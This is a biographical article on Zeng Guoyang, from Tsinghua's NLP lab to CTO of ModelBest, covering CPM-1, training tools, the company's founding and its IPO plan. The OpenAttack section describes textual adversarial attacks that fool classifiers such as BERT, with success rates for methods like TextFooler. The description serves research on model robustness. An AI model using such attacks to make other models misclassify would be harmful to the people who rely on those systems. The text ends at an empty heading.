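# Zeng Guoyang: from Tsinghua's language-processing lab to chief technology officer of ModelBest

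## Zeng's education and his research as a student at Tsinghua

Zeng Guoyang (曾国洋, born 1998) is a Chinese software engineer. He is a co-founder and the chief technology officer of ModelBest (面壁智能), a Beijing company that makes AI language models small enough to run on a phone or in a car. Before that, he helped build CPM-1, an early Chinese language model from 2020. His career covers nearly the whole history of large language models in China. He was an undergraduate when researchers still built a separate program for each language task, and he went into business with his former supervisor in his early twenties. In July 2026 China's state broadcaster put him on its list of ten "AI people" of the year. He was the youngest of them at 28, according to 唐 (2026), *眺望“AI在一起”的万千气象！《2026中国AI盛典》再次邀你“站在光里”*, written for the broadcaster's own video service. The honour mostly reflects his standing, because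 government commissions and national laboratories nominated the candidates and a panel of a hundred academicians, investors and media figures chose among them.

A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next piece of text. Its parameters are the numbers inside it that training gradually adjusts, and "2B" in a model's name means it has two billion of them. A large language model has enough parameters, and has been trained on enough text, to write and answer questions. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, teaches the model from general text. Developers then adapt the model to particular tasks with far less data. Natural language processing, or NLP, is an older and wider field that covers anything a computer does with human language, from translation to sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

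Zeng trained at THUNLP, the natural language processing lab of Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Sun Maosong and Liu Zhiyuan are professors. Liu taught Zeng and later became ModelBest's chief scientist while keeping his post at Tsinghua.

### School and the informatics olympiad

Most of the public account of Zeng's schooling comes from two newspaper pieces. According to *他们让汽车真正长出“大脑”* (2026), a profile of the company in the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), he taught himself to program at eight, won a gold medal in an informatics competition in his second year of senior high school, entered Tsinghua without sitting the usual entrance examination, and joined THUNLP in his second year there. *98年“AI天才”、面壁智能CTO曾国洋*, a June 2024 interview for the Global Times by 杨, 胡 and 王, gives much the same outline but describes him as an olympiad "champion" rather than a gold medallist.

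Calling Zeng the winner of a national final is a much bigger claim than calling him a gold medallist, because a final produces dozens of gold medals and only one winner. Neither newspaper names the contest, the year or his rank, and neither cites a medal list, so "gold medallist" is the safer description, though it too relies on press reports. Zeng told the Global Times reporters only that he had always done "all right" in his studies.

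An informatics olympiad is a programming contest for school pupils. Contestants have a fixed time to write programs that solve a few hard problems correctly and run fast enough. The China Computer Federation (CCF) dates its national olympiad to 1984. More than 100,000 students a year take part in the whole series of events, according to the foreword to CCF's syllabus, *全国青少年信息学奥林匹克系列竞赛大纲* (2023). The International Olympiad in Informatics is the level above the national contest. Nearly 400 contestants from over 90 countries and regions competed in Tashkent in August 2026, and China won three golds and a silver, according to 包 (2026), *中国队在第38届国际信息学奥赛斩获3金1银*, a Xinhua news agency report.

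To choose its 2026 international team, China put the top 48 finishers in the previous year's national olympiad through a further selection, which Crysfly (2026) describes in *IOI 2026 China Team Selection* on the programming site Codeforces. Homework counted for 10 per cent of the score and three contests in December for 54 per cent. The best 30 then sat two more contests in February, worth the remaining 36 per cent. The rules may have been different in Zeng's day, and neither newspaper reports that he was on the international team.

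Olympiad results can also help Chinese students get into university. Most applicants depend on their marks in the national entrance examination, the gaokao. A good olympiad prize can lower the mark a university requires, and a result near the top can bring *baosong* (保送), admission by recommendation without an examination. Both newspapers use this word for Zeng, which is consistent with a high placing at national level but does not show what that placing was.

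The Global Times interview says that Zeng graduated from Tsinghua with a bachelor's degree in computer science, but gives no date. 北京青年报 reports that he was in his third year in 2019 and graduated in the year that the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. That was 2020. If his course took four years, he would have entered Tsinghua in 2016, won his medal in about 2015 and joined the lab in 2017 or 2018. These dates are inferences, and the newspaper is a little loose with its own. It places GPT-3 at the end of the year, while Zeng told 杨 and colleagues that he signed up in May to try it. By his own account, he first came across the idea of AI at 17, in late 2015, which by this estimate was after the medal, when he was already a programmer.

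### OpenAttack

The ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, lists four papers on its author page *Guoyang Zeng*. Only the earliest could count as student research. The next two, from 2022, are about running and compressing large models, and the last is from 2026.

The early paper is *OpenAttack: An Open-source Textual Adversarial Attack Toolkit*. Zeng is listed first of nine authors, but a footnote credits him and Fanchao Qi with equal contributions, which makes them joint first authors. Liu is the corresponding author and Sun is listed last. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) first posted the paper in September 2020, a few months after Zeng probably graduated, so some of the work must date from his final year as a student. The conference version, Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2021), followed in August 2021, in a part of the programme for working software. The footnote does not show who wrote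 the code, but the latest change in a public copy of the *OpenAttack* repository is under the initials ZGY, which suggests that Zeng was maintaining the program himself.

A textual adversarial attack is a small change of wording that makes a model misclassify a text. In an invented example, a classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) correctly labels the film review "The plot is dull and the acting is flat" as negative. Replacing "dull" with "tedious" leaves the complaint the same to a human reader, but the classifier may switch its label to positive. If it does, the new sentence is an adversarial example.

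In the paper's notation, a victim model F correctly labels a text x as y. The attack turns x into a slightly different text x̂, whose true label is still y but which F labels ŷ ≠ y. The true label must stay the same because otherwise F's new label may not be a mistake. Replacing "dull" with "brilliant", for example, may well change F's label, but it also changes what the sentence means.

Attacks can alter single characters, words or whole sentences. They also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate how each change to the input would affect the output. With less access, the attacker sees only the model's scores, say 80 per cent negative and 20 per cent positive, or only the final label. A blind attack uses no information about the model. Many word-level methods are greedy: they try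 substitutes for a word, keep the one that most lowers the score of the correct label, and move on to the next word until the label changes.

By 2020 researchers had published many such methods, each with its own code, target models and way of measuring success, which made them hard to compare. OpenAttack combined fifteen of them in one program with seven modules. An attack on the film review would go roughly as follows. DataManager loads the lists of synonyms and any ready-made models. TextProcessor splits the review into words and analyses its grammar. Victim wraps the classifier so that the other modules can get labels, scores or gradients from it in the same way, whatever software it runs on. Attacker contains the fifteen methods and runs the search, using candidate substitutes such as "tedious" from AttackAssist. Metric measures how much the altered review differs from the original in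 wording and meaning, and whether it is still fluent and grammatical. AttackEval repeats the process over a whole dataset and reports how often the attack succeeded, how many queries to the classifier it took and how long it ran.

A rival, *TextAttack* (2020) by John Morris and colleagues, had already come out that May. It broke sixteen attacks down into four interchangeable parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of transforming the text and a search method. Adding another attack often took only one or two new parts, but Zeng and colleagues thought the scheme too rigid for attacks that rewrite a whole sentence. They let programmers decide the structure of each attack and standardised the work around it, which made the attacks somewhat less uniform but widened coverage. They also let users run several attack processes at once and added support for Chinese, whereas TextAttack then handled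 only English.

To test the toolkit, they ran all fifteen attacks against BERT, a pre-trained model from Google that learns by filling in missing words. They had adapted it to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, which it did with about 90 per cent accuracy. They drew 1,000 sentences it had labelled correctly and allowed each attack at most 500 queries per sentence. The table gives seven of the fifteen results. Similarity of meaning is scored automatically, and higher is better.

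| Attack | What it changes | Information it uses | Success rate | Similarity of meaning | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | Scores | 90% | 0.87 | 5.75 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Words | Scores | 87% | 0.86 | 2.38 |
| SememePSO | Words | Scores | 82% | 0.89 | 102.44 |
| SCPN | Whole sentence | None | 68% | 0.56 | 3.58 |
| HotFlip | Words | Gradients | 47% | 0.93 | 2.77 |
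| DeepWordBug | Characters | Scores | 46% | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| SEA | Whole sentence | Final label | 12% | 0.90 | 37.10 |

TextFooler changed the label in nine cases out of ten while altering about 11 per cent of the words, even though the classifier looked reliable on ordinary text. All four gradient-based attacks in the study had full access to the model, yet each succeeded less than half the time.

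The success rates need some care, though. SCPN paraphrases the whole sentence, and with a similarity of 0.56, some of its "successes" may have changed what the review said. The paper reports no check by human readers, so the condition that the true label must stay the same rests on automatic measures. The limit of 500 queries may also have hurt methods that need many queries. Genetic, which imitates natural selection, averaged 242 queries and succeeded only 36 per cent of the time. Adding a second process cut SememePSO's time from 102 seconds a sentence to 52. It slowed only one attack, the sentence generator GAN, from 0.6 seconds to 2, because the overhead took more time than the extra process saved.

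Zeng and Qi's team contributed engineering. They reimplemented fifteen attacks that other people had devised, compared the results with the published ones to confirm that the code was correct, and put all the attacks behind one interface. They conceded that someone could misuse the toolkit against working systems, but argued that it was better to face this risk than to ignore it, since research on attacks had also improved defences in computer vision.

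Other researchers used OpenAttack. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) names TextAttack and OpenAttack as the two notable libraries of their kind and takes attack methods from them for its experiments. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a study of attacks on Tibetan text, rates OpenAttack the more flexible of the two and describes both as covering only English and Chinese. Zeng and colleagues had expected other languages to be easy to add, since a user would only have to rewrite the TextProcessor module, but years later few had apparently been added.

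### How Liu came to choose him

According to 北京青年报, Liu picked Zeng out because he had all-round technical ability on the lab's projects. The newspaper gives this explanation in one paraphrased sentence, with no comment from Liu, in a profile that admires the company throughout. The sentence also combines two choices that were probably some years apart, selecting a capable student and steering him towards a start-up. It places this before the arrival of pre-training, although BERT was already in wide use by 2019.

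The reason is believable, because OpenAttack needed someone who could get fifteen unrelated research programs working together, handle two languages, divide the work among several processors and write an interface that other people could use. A lab about to build something large would want such a person, whatever his record as a theorist. In 2019, however, the lab felt no great urgency. Zeng told 杨 and colleagues that he and others in the lab then saw little distance between their own NLP research and the best work abroad. GPT-3's release changed that view the following year.

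## CPM-1 and the tools for training large models, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and could do a new task after reading a few examples, with no further training. Zeng told the Beijing Youth Daily that GPT-3 was about to replace the NLP research he had been doing for several years, and that it was the first time he had seen "real intelligence". He sounded more hopeful in the interview with 杨 and colleagues. He had felt that a major breakthrough was coming, which helped persuade him and Liu to build their own large model.

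Newspapers give two dates for GPT-3, May 2020 and the end of that year. May fits better, because OpenAI published its paper on the model that month and the Tsinghua team had published its response by early December. 杨 and colleagues date the decision to build a Chinese model to the end of 2020, which also looks a little late, because by December the team had already gathered its text, trained the model for two weeks and written up the results.

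### How the team built CPM-1

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020) wrote in *CPM* that they trained their own model because about 93 per cent of the words in GPT-3's training text were English and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's parameters. The model, later called CPM-1, had 2.6 billion parameters, about a sixty-seventh as many as GPT-3. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a research institute, supplied the computing power and web services.

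According to the Beijing Youth Daily, no large body of Chinese text was ready for use, so the team collected its own. It ended up with about 100 GB, compared with 570 GB for GPT-3. Encyclopedias supplied 40 GB, web pages 39 GB, stories and news 10 GB each, and dialogue 1 GB. The internet company NetEase, the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the academic search site AMiner helped collect the text. Earlier Chinese models had mostly processed text one character at a time, although many Chinese words have two or more characters. The team therefore built a new vocabulary that included common whole words.

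Hardware was the other difficulty. The Beijing Youth Daily reports that no machine room in China could support training a large model, so the team worked with Tsinghua's high-performance computing group to rack the servers, connect them and tune their performance. The claim about China is probably an exaggeration, and more likely the team had no suitable cluster it could use. CPM-1 needed 64 V100s, which are Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres, and by April 2021 Huawei and its partners had trained PanGu-α, a Chinese model nearly eighty times as large.

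The model trained for 20,000 steps, each using 3,072 passages of up to 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text it learns to predict), or at most 63 billion tokens in total. It did not fit on one GPU during training, so the team split its layers across several.

Zhang, Han and colleagues then tested the model without training it on the test tasks. To sort a news headline by topic, for example, they put each possible topic into the sentence "This passage is about ...", added the headline after it, and chose the topic whose version the model assigned the highest probability.

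| Test | Task | CPM-1 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | Choose a headline's topic from four | 70.3% | 25% |
| IFLYTEK | Choose an app's category from four | 70.8% | 25% |
| ChID | Choose the missing idiom from ten | 68.5% | 10% |
| OCNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 44.2% | 33% |
| CMRC2018 | Answer a question from a passage, word for word | 1.3% | not given |

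CPM-1 was good at choosing between ready-made answers but poor at producing exact ones. On the reading test, it tended to write long, repetitive sentences when a short phrase was needed. Its OCNLI result is also weaker than it looks, since always answering "neither" would have scored 37 per cent. However, the model could pick up a pattern from very few examples. Given "America Capital Washington", "China Capital Beijing" and "Japan Capital", it wrote "Tokyo".

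The public could try such completions on a web page that finished whatever the user began to type. *面壁智能 CTO 曾国洋荣膺央视《2026 中国 AI 盛典》“年度 AI 人物”* (2026), a promotional article on the finance site 中金在线, calls this page a "typewriter" and treats it as the beginning of China's large models. The page was probably one of the demonstrations that Zeng built with three colleagues.

### Why training needs so much memory

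Training a model takes far more memory than storing its parameters. Han, Zeng and colleagues (2022) explain in *BMInf* that the usual method stores five numbers for each parameter.

| What the GPU stores | Bytes per parameter | For 2.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The parameter, in 16 bits | 2 | 5.2 GB |
| Its gradient (which way to change it, and how strongly) | 2 | 5.2 GB |
| A more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter | 4 | 10.4 GB |
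| A running average of past gradients | 4 | 10.4 GB |
| A running average of their squares | 4 | 10.4 GB |
| Total | 16 | 41.6 GB |

The program keeps the precise copy because many of the changes to the parameters are so small that 16-bit rounding would erase them. The optimizer, which updates the parameters, uses the two averages to set the size of each change. The 42 GB total already exceeds the 16 or 32 GB of memory on a V100, and it doesn't include the activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps to compute the gradients.

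Adding GPUs does not reduce the memory each one needs if every GPU holds a complete copy of all this and works on different text. With eight GPUs, each would still need 42 GB. If they divide the five numbers among themselves, each holds about 5.2 GB. Microsoft's ZeRO, the "zero redundancy optimizer", works this way. When the calculation reaches a layer, the GPUs send one another their shares of its parameters, compute with the whole layer and then discard the shares they received. This increases traffic between the machines.

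In June 2021, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2021) presented *CPM-2*, a model for Chinese and English with 11 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needed 176 GB of memory. They split each copy of the model over four GPUs, leaving 44 GB on each, and used an early stage of ZeRO to spread the optimizer's state further.

They also saved computation by building each stage on the last. They trained CPM-2 on Chinese, continued with Chinese and English together, and then duplicated parts of the result to make a version with 198 billion parameters. That version is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks and each token passes through only one. The 11-billion-parameter version beat Google's mT5-XXL (13 billion parameters) on most of the tests they chose. The largest gain was on primary-school word problems in Chinese (69.4 per cent against 61.6), while mT5-XXL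 scored slightly higher in reading comprehension. Zeng was one of four people who prepared the training text.

### BMTrain, BMInf and BMCook

The team then turned its methods into tools and published them through OpenBMB, its open-source community. BMTrain is used to train models, BMInf to run them and BMCook to make them smaller.

BMTrain, first released in February 2022, applies ZeRO to models written in PyTorch, the standard programming library. The programmer replaces a few PyTorch components with BMTrain's versions, and the tool divides memory across the GPUs and tries to send data while they are calculating. On the tool's project page, *Efficient Training for Big Models*, its developers compare it with Microsoft's DeepSpeed on a 13-billion-parameter model and 32 V100 GPUs. With a batch size of 24, BMTrain processed 29.4 samples a second, about 20 per cent more than the 24.4 of the best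 DeepSpeed set-up. With a batch size of 8, the gain was 6 per cent. With a batch size of 32, every DeepSpeed set-up ran out of memory.

The page gives these speeds per GPU, which cannot be right. A model of this size needs roughly 40 trillion operations for one sample of 512 tokens, so 24 samples a second would require almost eight times a V100's top speed. The figures are plausible as totals for all 32 GPUs, and the comparison between the two tools is valid either way.

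BMTrain can also move the optimizer's numbers into the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and larger than a GPU's. ModelCenter's developers, whose library of models is built on BMTrain, trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two GPUs with 40 GB of memory each. Together, those GPUs could hold less than half of the full 176 GB.

The developers had released BMInf in September 2021 for people who wanted to use a large model but had only one GPU. It first quantizes the model, storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 or 32. CPM-2 still needs about 11 GB after that, so BMInf keeps most of the model in ordinary memory and loads it onto the GPU in pieces. It reserves two areas of GPU memory so that the next piece can load into one while the GPU computes with the piece in the other, which avoids most of the waiting.

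In this way Han and colleagues ran CPM-2 on a GTX 1060, a graphics card for home computers with 6 GB of memory, at about four tokens a second. On data-centre GPUs they measured speeds four to six times those of the existing tools.

They also tested BMInf on prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by training only a short string of artificial tokens added to the input, leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. CPM-2 needed 16 V100 GPUs for this with DeepSpeed and Nvidia's Megatron training software, and one with BMInf. The "nearly 10 times speedup" that Han and colleagues report is per GPU (6.4 samples a second against 0.66), so the 16 GPUs together were still faster than the one. With BMInf, accuracy fell from 90.9 to 87.4 per cent on a test of matching classical poems and from 88.4 to 85.3 per cent on one of matching questions. That loss is not trivial, though a laboratory with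 a single GPU may readily accept it.

BMCook, released in March 2022, produces a smaller or cheaper model from a large one by combining four methods:

- Quantization, as in BMInf.
- Pruning, which sets some parameters to zero. The fast version zeroes two in every four, a pattern that recent Nvidia chips can exploit.
- Distillation, which trains the compressed model to reproduce the internal values of the original.
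- "MoEfication", which divides certain layers into blocks and uses only some of them for each input, much like the experts in CPM-2.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *BMCook*, tried the combination on T5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter English model from Google. They cut its "activated size", the amount of the model used in a calculation, from 2.42 GB to 0.20 GB. They reported keeping over 97 per cent of its performance, which holds for accuracy on two classification tests and for the more lenient score on a question-answering test. The share of answers that matched exactly fell from 87.5 to 83.2 per cent, which is 95 per cent of the original. Quantization alone had barely reduced performance. Much of the drop in exact matches came with MoEfication, the last step, which does not shrink the stored file because the unused blocks must remain available.

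The team used the three tools together on CPM-Ant, a Chinese model with 10 billion parameters. Training started on 29 May 2022 and was expected to take five months, according to the plan published on *CPM-Live* (2022). The team published a daily log of the work. On 20 June zh-zheng (2022), who kept the log, wrote that training had run steadily for a day after a restart. A GPU had run out of memory the day before, perhaps because its free memory had broken up into pieces too small to use.

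Training took 68 days and cost 430,000 yuan, according to the *CPM-Live* page for the finished model. The team used BMTrain to train the model, BMCook to make versions with 300 million to 7 billion parameters, and BMInf to run it on small GPUs. The team adjusted only 6.3 million parameters for each task, and the model got the best result on three of six Chinese tests, ahead of CPM-2 and a model with 245 billion parameters.

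### Was CPM-1 China's first large language model?

Zeng said when he accepted his award in July 2026 that he had developed "China's first large model" with BAAI's support, and both newspapers use similar words. In 2020, Zhang, Han and colleagues instead called CPM the largest Chinese pre-trained language model they knew of, and they cited several earlier ones, including Baidu's ERNIE and Huawei's NEZHA, both from 2019. ERNIE and NEZHA were built mainly to analyse text, but CDial-GPT, the dialogue model the researchers used for comparison, already generated Chinese text.

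So the claim depends on what counts as "large", and two papers Zeng co-authored differ on this. The BMInf paper describes big models as those with billions of parameters. CPM-1 meets that standard, and the team's papers mention no earlier general-purpose Chinese text generator of that size. The BMCook paper says striking new abilities appear especially above 10 billion parameters. CPM-1 is well below that size, and the lab's first model to exceed it, CPM-2, came out two months after the 200-billion-parameter PanGu-α.

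Google's mT5, a multilingual model that handles Chinese, came out in October 2020 with versions of up to 13 billion parameters. CPM-1 was therefore not the first large model for Chinese, though it could still be the first from China. It was probably the first general-purpose Chinese-language generator with more than a billion parameters, which is notable but much narrower than the slogan.

### Did Zeng lead it?

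The Beijing Youth Daily writes that Zeng set up the project and led the team that trained the model, but near the end of the same article it says only that he "took part in" BAAI's language-model project that year. The article on 中金在线 calls him the "core engineering lead" (核心工程负责人), in charge of the training framework, the scheduling of computing power and putting the model to use.

According to an appendix to the 2020 paper, Liu Zhiyuan, Huang Minlie and Han Wentao "designed and led the research". Zhang Zhengyan, Han Xu and Zhou Hao wrote the large models and the code that split them across GPUs, and four other people built the training infrastructure. Zeng is listed twice, as one of four people who made the demonstrations and as the only person who carried out the human evaluations. The paper reports only automatic scores, so the team seems to have used his evaluations for its own judgement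 of the model. Of the three duties the company credits to him, only putting the model to use matches the appendix. The training framework cannot be BMTrain, which came more than a year later.

Zeng's place in the author list, 14th of 25, is weaker evidence. In this field the first authors have usually done most of the hands-on work and the last are usually the professors, while the order in between may mean very little. But a main builder would normally be listed near the front, as Zeng was on the OpenAttack paper.

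The appendix, which the team wrote at the time and organized by task, deserves more weight than an unsigned promotional article from 2026, and on that evidence Zeng was a contributor to CPM-1, not its leader. The publicity may have exaggerated his role in 2020 because of his later standing. But an appendix can also leave out work, especially the routine work of keeping servers running, which researchers seldom count as a contribution, and Zeng may have done a lot of it.

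The evidence that he was a leading engineer is stronger for BMInf, whose paper lists him second of nine authors and as one of three equal contributors. He was 12th of 19 authors on CPM-2 and fifth of nine on BMCook. The project pages for BMTrain and CPM-Ant credit no individuals, so his share in those is unclear. The papers also record his change of employer, from OpenBMB and BAAI on the BMInf paper in May 2022 to Model Best Inc. on the BMCook paper by December.

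## The founding of ModelBest and its turn to on-device models

ModelBest was about four months old when the BMCook paper named it in December 2022. Its team had already published most of its work, including its training tools and CPM-Ant, under the name OpenBMB.

### From OpenBMB to a company

According to the Beijing Youth Daily, the founders started OpenBMB before they set up the company. They wanted to make models with more than ten billion parameters quicker to train, adapt and run, so that more people could use them. 李 (2026), in *200亿估值清华系独角兽加入AI上市潮 面壁智能启动IPO*, a report for the STAR Market Daily, instead describes OpenBMB as created jointly by the company and the Tsinghua lab. The Beijing Youth Daily's order is more likely, because Zeng already listed OpenBMB as his affiliation in May 2022.

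Zeng told the Beijing Youth Daily that ModelBest attracted staff largely because of OpenBMB's reputation among academics.

The company took its Chinese name from the community. Zeng told 杨 and colleagues that "BMB" sounds rather like *mianbi* (面壁), "facing the wall". Many of the team were also fans of Liu Cixin's science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which the "Wallfacers" (面壁者) have to plan humanity's defence against an alien invasion without telling anyone what they are thinking. Zeng said the book had influenced his own choice of career.

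The team's first funding was 6 million yuan, which the Beijing Youth Daily describes as a friendly sponsorship, without naming the sponsor or the date. It would have covered only about 14 training runs like CPM-Ant's, with nothing left for salaries. In August 2022 the team registered the company and rented a little over 100 square metres in the office building next door.

### Who founded it, and when

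杨 and colleagues write that Liu Zhiyuan led the founding of ModelBest in 2021 and that Zeng was one of three core people in the venture. The Beijing Youth Daily reports that Zeng and Liu founded it together in 2022. Both dates could be right, since 李 reported in 2026 that Liu began to incubate a company in 2021 and that it was formally established in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

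That report gets other dates wrong. It puts CPM-1 in 2021, a year late, and says a student team at Stanford copied one of ModelBest's models in June 2023, although this happened in mid-2024. But 智东西's *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026) and 杨's *面壁智能启动IPO* (2026) also give August 2022, and the change of affiliation on Zeng's papers is consistent with that date. The project therefore probably began in 2021 and the company in August 2022.

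The accounts also differ over who founded ModelBest. The Tsinghua lab's news page calls it a company "our group incubated" in one headline and a start-up by the group's graduates in another. The second description fits Zeng better than Liu. 智东西 introduces Liu and the chief executive, Li Dahai, as co-founders and does not mention Zeng. However, Zeng was appearing in public as co-founder and chief technology officer by April 2023, so the company did not add the title later to suit his fame. Liu probably took the lead, as 杨 and colleagues say, since he ran the research and Zeng had been his student.

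### Wang Xiaochuan's visit

At the start of 2023, when ChatGPT had just become famous, ModelBest had fewer than ten people. Zeng told the Beijing Youth Daily that Wang Xiaochuan, a Tsinghua graduate who had founded the search company Sogou, visited around then to see what the company had built.

Wang asked whether the model could write four rounds of conversation between a doctor and a patient. Zeng said he could try but couldn't promise anything. The model produced all four, with sensible questions and answers. Wang walked up to the projector screen and read the text several times. Zeng said everyone in the room was astonished, including his own team, who had not expected the model to follow instructions so well. He guessed that Wang was struck to find a small Chinese team doing this when everyone was talking about ChatGPT.

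The story depends on Zeng's memory of an event more than three years earlier, and the newspaper has no comment from Wang. One good answer is also weak evidence of how well a model works. Pre-training alone does not make a model do what the user asks, as CPM-1's rambling answers had shown. If Zeng's account is right, the surprise suggests that the people who built the new model did not yet know how well it followed instructions.

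### Zhihu's investment and Li Dahai's arrival

Zhihu, the question-and-answer site that had helped collect text for CPM-1, became an investor in ModelBest and its first large customer. *知乎发布“知海图AI”中文大模型 已开启内测* (李, 2023) reports that on 13 April 2023 Zhihu announced a strategic investment in the company and a jointly developed Chinese model, Zhihaitu AI (知海图AI). The model's first job was to summarise the answers to questions on Zhihu's list of popular topics. Zeng told the audience that it had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 at this task in tests. The report does not include scores or identify who judged the summaries, and the claim covers only one narrow use.

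Li Dahai took part in that announcement as a partner and chief technology officer at Zhihu. He still held those posts in late May, when the two companies presented the chatbot model Luca, according to Fan's *Zhihu raises curtain on large language model Luca* (2023). Neither report mentions a position for him at ModelBest. By June 2024 he was ModelBest's chief executive, and he then resigned as Zhihu's chief technology officer to concentrate on ModelBest but remained a Zhihu director, according to Yicai Global's *Model Best’s CEO Quits as Tech Chief at Quora-Like Zhihu*.

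He therefore did both jobs for a time. According to 李's 2026 report, he joined as chairman and chief executive "not long after" the founding, along with an angel round (an early investment) led by Zhihu. If that round was the investment announced in April 2023, he most likely took over later that year, though the exact date is unclear.

Li was not there when the company began, so "co-founder" in his case means someone who joined early and shaped the business. The title has some justification, since ModelBest was tiny when Zhihu invested, its founders came from a university lab, and Li had managed technology for a product with a very large number of users. 李's 2026 report calls Liu and Li the company's twin engines of "research and engineering". That description gives Li, the chief executive, too much credit and Zeng too little, because Zeng was responsible for developing the models.

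The company grew quickly under this arrangement. By June 2024 it had more than 100 people, and Zeng, then 26, led all its work on large models. He told Yang and colleagues that he sometimes missed writing code.

### Why the company turned away from the cloud

Zhihaitu and Luca were cloud products, meaning their models ran in a data centre and the user's phone or computer only sent the question and displayed the answer. An on-device model runs on the phone, car or computer itself.

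Zeng told the Beijing Youth Daily that ModelBest changed course in the second half of 2023 because cloud models cost a lot of money and it was unclear how the company would earn any from them. He added that "on-device model" was not yet a well-defined idea.

The first reason is cost. A company that offers a cloud model has to pay for training it and then for computing every answer, so a popular free chatbot can lose more money the more people use it. With an on-device model, the customer has already bought the processor and pays for the electricity. The developer still has to train the model and adapt it to different chips, which the Beijing Youth Daily describes as a major engineering task, but an extra question costs the developer almost nothing. A company with a few dozen staff also had little chance of outspending the large internet firms on data centres.

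On-device models also let ModelBest sell to manufacturers instead of having to persuade the public to pay for a chatbot. Manufacturers want functions that respond quickly and keep working without a connection, so that a driver can still open the window in a tunnel, for example. Cars have been the company's fastest market. 智东西 reports that Changan, SAIC and Geely have put its models into production cars and that several hundred thousand vehicles were due to carry them in 2026.

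Phones are a less secure market. 郑 reports in *面壁智能启动IPO辅导* that ModelBest's models have entered the supply chain for Samsung's flagship phones, but that phone makers are increasingly developing their own models, such as Xiaomi's MiMo. Li, who has an obvious interest in the outcome, predicts that outside suppliers will provide 70 per cent of on-device AI, by analogy with self-driving systems, which many carmakers buy from specialists. But a phone maker that can afford a large research team may prefer to develop such a central function itself.

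The change was probably more gradual than the single decision Zeng's account suggests. He also told the Beijing Youth Daily that the first MiniCPM, the small model that made the company well known in 2024, began as a trial run during work on its fourth generation of models. The team trained a light version to check its methods, found that it did better than some foreign models several times its size, and decided to release it. The company had apparently started looking at on-device models in 2023 for business reasons, and the unexpectedly good result made that choice much easier to defend.

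### Investors and owners

Investors came in stages. 杨's 2026 report lists the rounds after the seed money, and 智东西 adds the latest one.

| Round | Investors |
|---|---|
| Angel | Zhihu (lead), the model developer Zhipu |
| Later rounds | Primavera Capital, Huawei's investment arm Hubble, Beijing's AI industry fund and others |
| B, B+ and C, 2025 | Hongtai, Guozhong Capital, a private-equity arm of the bank CICC and others |
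| D, February 2026 | China Telecom's investment arm, CITIC Goldstone and others |
| New round, completed by 15 July 2026 | State funds, a centrally owned state company, carmakers and other industrial investors, financial investors |

ModelBest raised more than 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, over 800 times its seed money, at a valuation above 20 billion yuan. 李's 2026 report attributes these figures to an unnamed person familiar with the matter, so they are less certain than audited figures. One English translation mistakenly gives the valuation as 200 billion, but 亿 means 100 million, so the 200亿 in the headlines is 20 billion.

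The company's listing papers show that it has no controlling shareholder. The largest holder is Beijing Qingyu Qihang Technology Centre (北京清语启航科技中心), a limited partnership with 16.45 per cent. Liu is third with 6.79 per cent and Li fourth with 5.92 per cent, according to 中国基金报's *知名AI独角兽面壁智能，启动IPO* (2026), which does not name the second-largest holder. At a valuation of 20 billion yuan, Liu's shares would be worth about 1.36 billion and Li's about 1.18 billion. Li's stake is nearly as large as Liu's, which suggests that the company treated him as a founder in more than title.

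Zeng's stake is unknown. If he holds shares in his own name, he either is the unnamed second-largest owner or holds no more than Li's 5.92 per cent. He may also hold some through a partnership, as founders and staff of Chinese start-ups often do. Qingyu Qihang could be such a partnership, since its name includes the first character of Tsinghua and the character for "language", but the reports do not identify its partners.

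### The plan to list in Shanghai

On 5 August 2026 ModelBest became a joint-stock company, the legal form it needed in order to sell shares to the public. Gasgoo's *ModelBest Sprints for STAR Market, First On-Device Large Model Stock Awaits Listing* (2026) calls this a "shareholding restructuring". On 11 August it registered for listing guidance with the Beijing office of China's securities regulator, as 第一财经's *面壁智能启动IPO* (2026) reports from the regulator's notice. (智东西 wrongly names the Shanghai office.)

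During guidance, a securities firm, here CITIC Securities, teaches the company's directors and main shareholders the duties of a listed company and puts the company's accounts and controls in order. The company applies to an exchange and publishes a prospectus only after this stage. CITIC Goldstone, one of the February investors, belongs to the same group as CITIC Securities, so the adviser's group also stands to gain if the listing succeeds.

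A person close to ModelBest told 财新 (*端侧模型企业面壁智能启动IPO辅导 最新估值超200亿元*, 2026) that the company planned to list by the end of the year and that the price of its share options had doubled. ModelBest may be the first large-model company to use the "fifth standard" of the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. This standard admits companies that do not yet make a profit. In June 2026 the exchange specified that a large-model company using the standard must have released at least one large model and brought it into large-scale use.

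As evidence of this, ModelBest can cite the cars that use its models and more than 43 million downloads of MiniCPM. The downloads are weaker evidence of a business, because the models are free and one developer may download them many times. Choosing this standard would also suggest that ModelBest has not fully solved the second problem Zeng described in 2023, how to make money, since the exchange intends the standard for AI companies that do not yet have substantial revenue. Without published accounts, outsiders cannot tell how much carmakers and phone makers pay ModelBest.

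A prospectus would normally include Zeng's official biography, any seat he has on the board and the size of his shareholding. No prospectus or later filing appeared in news searches up to early December 2026, so these details are unavailable, and the plan to list by the end of the year looks hard to meet.

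## Zeng's technical work and public views as CTO

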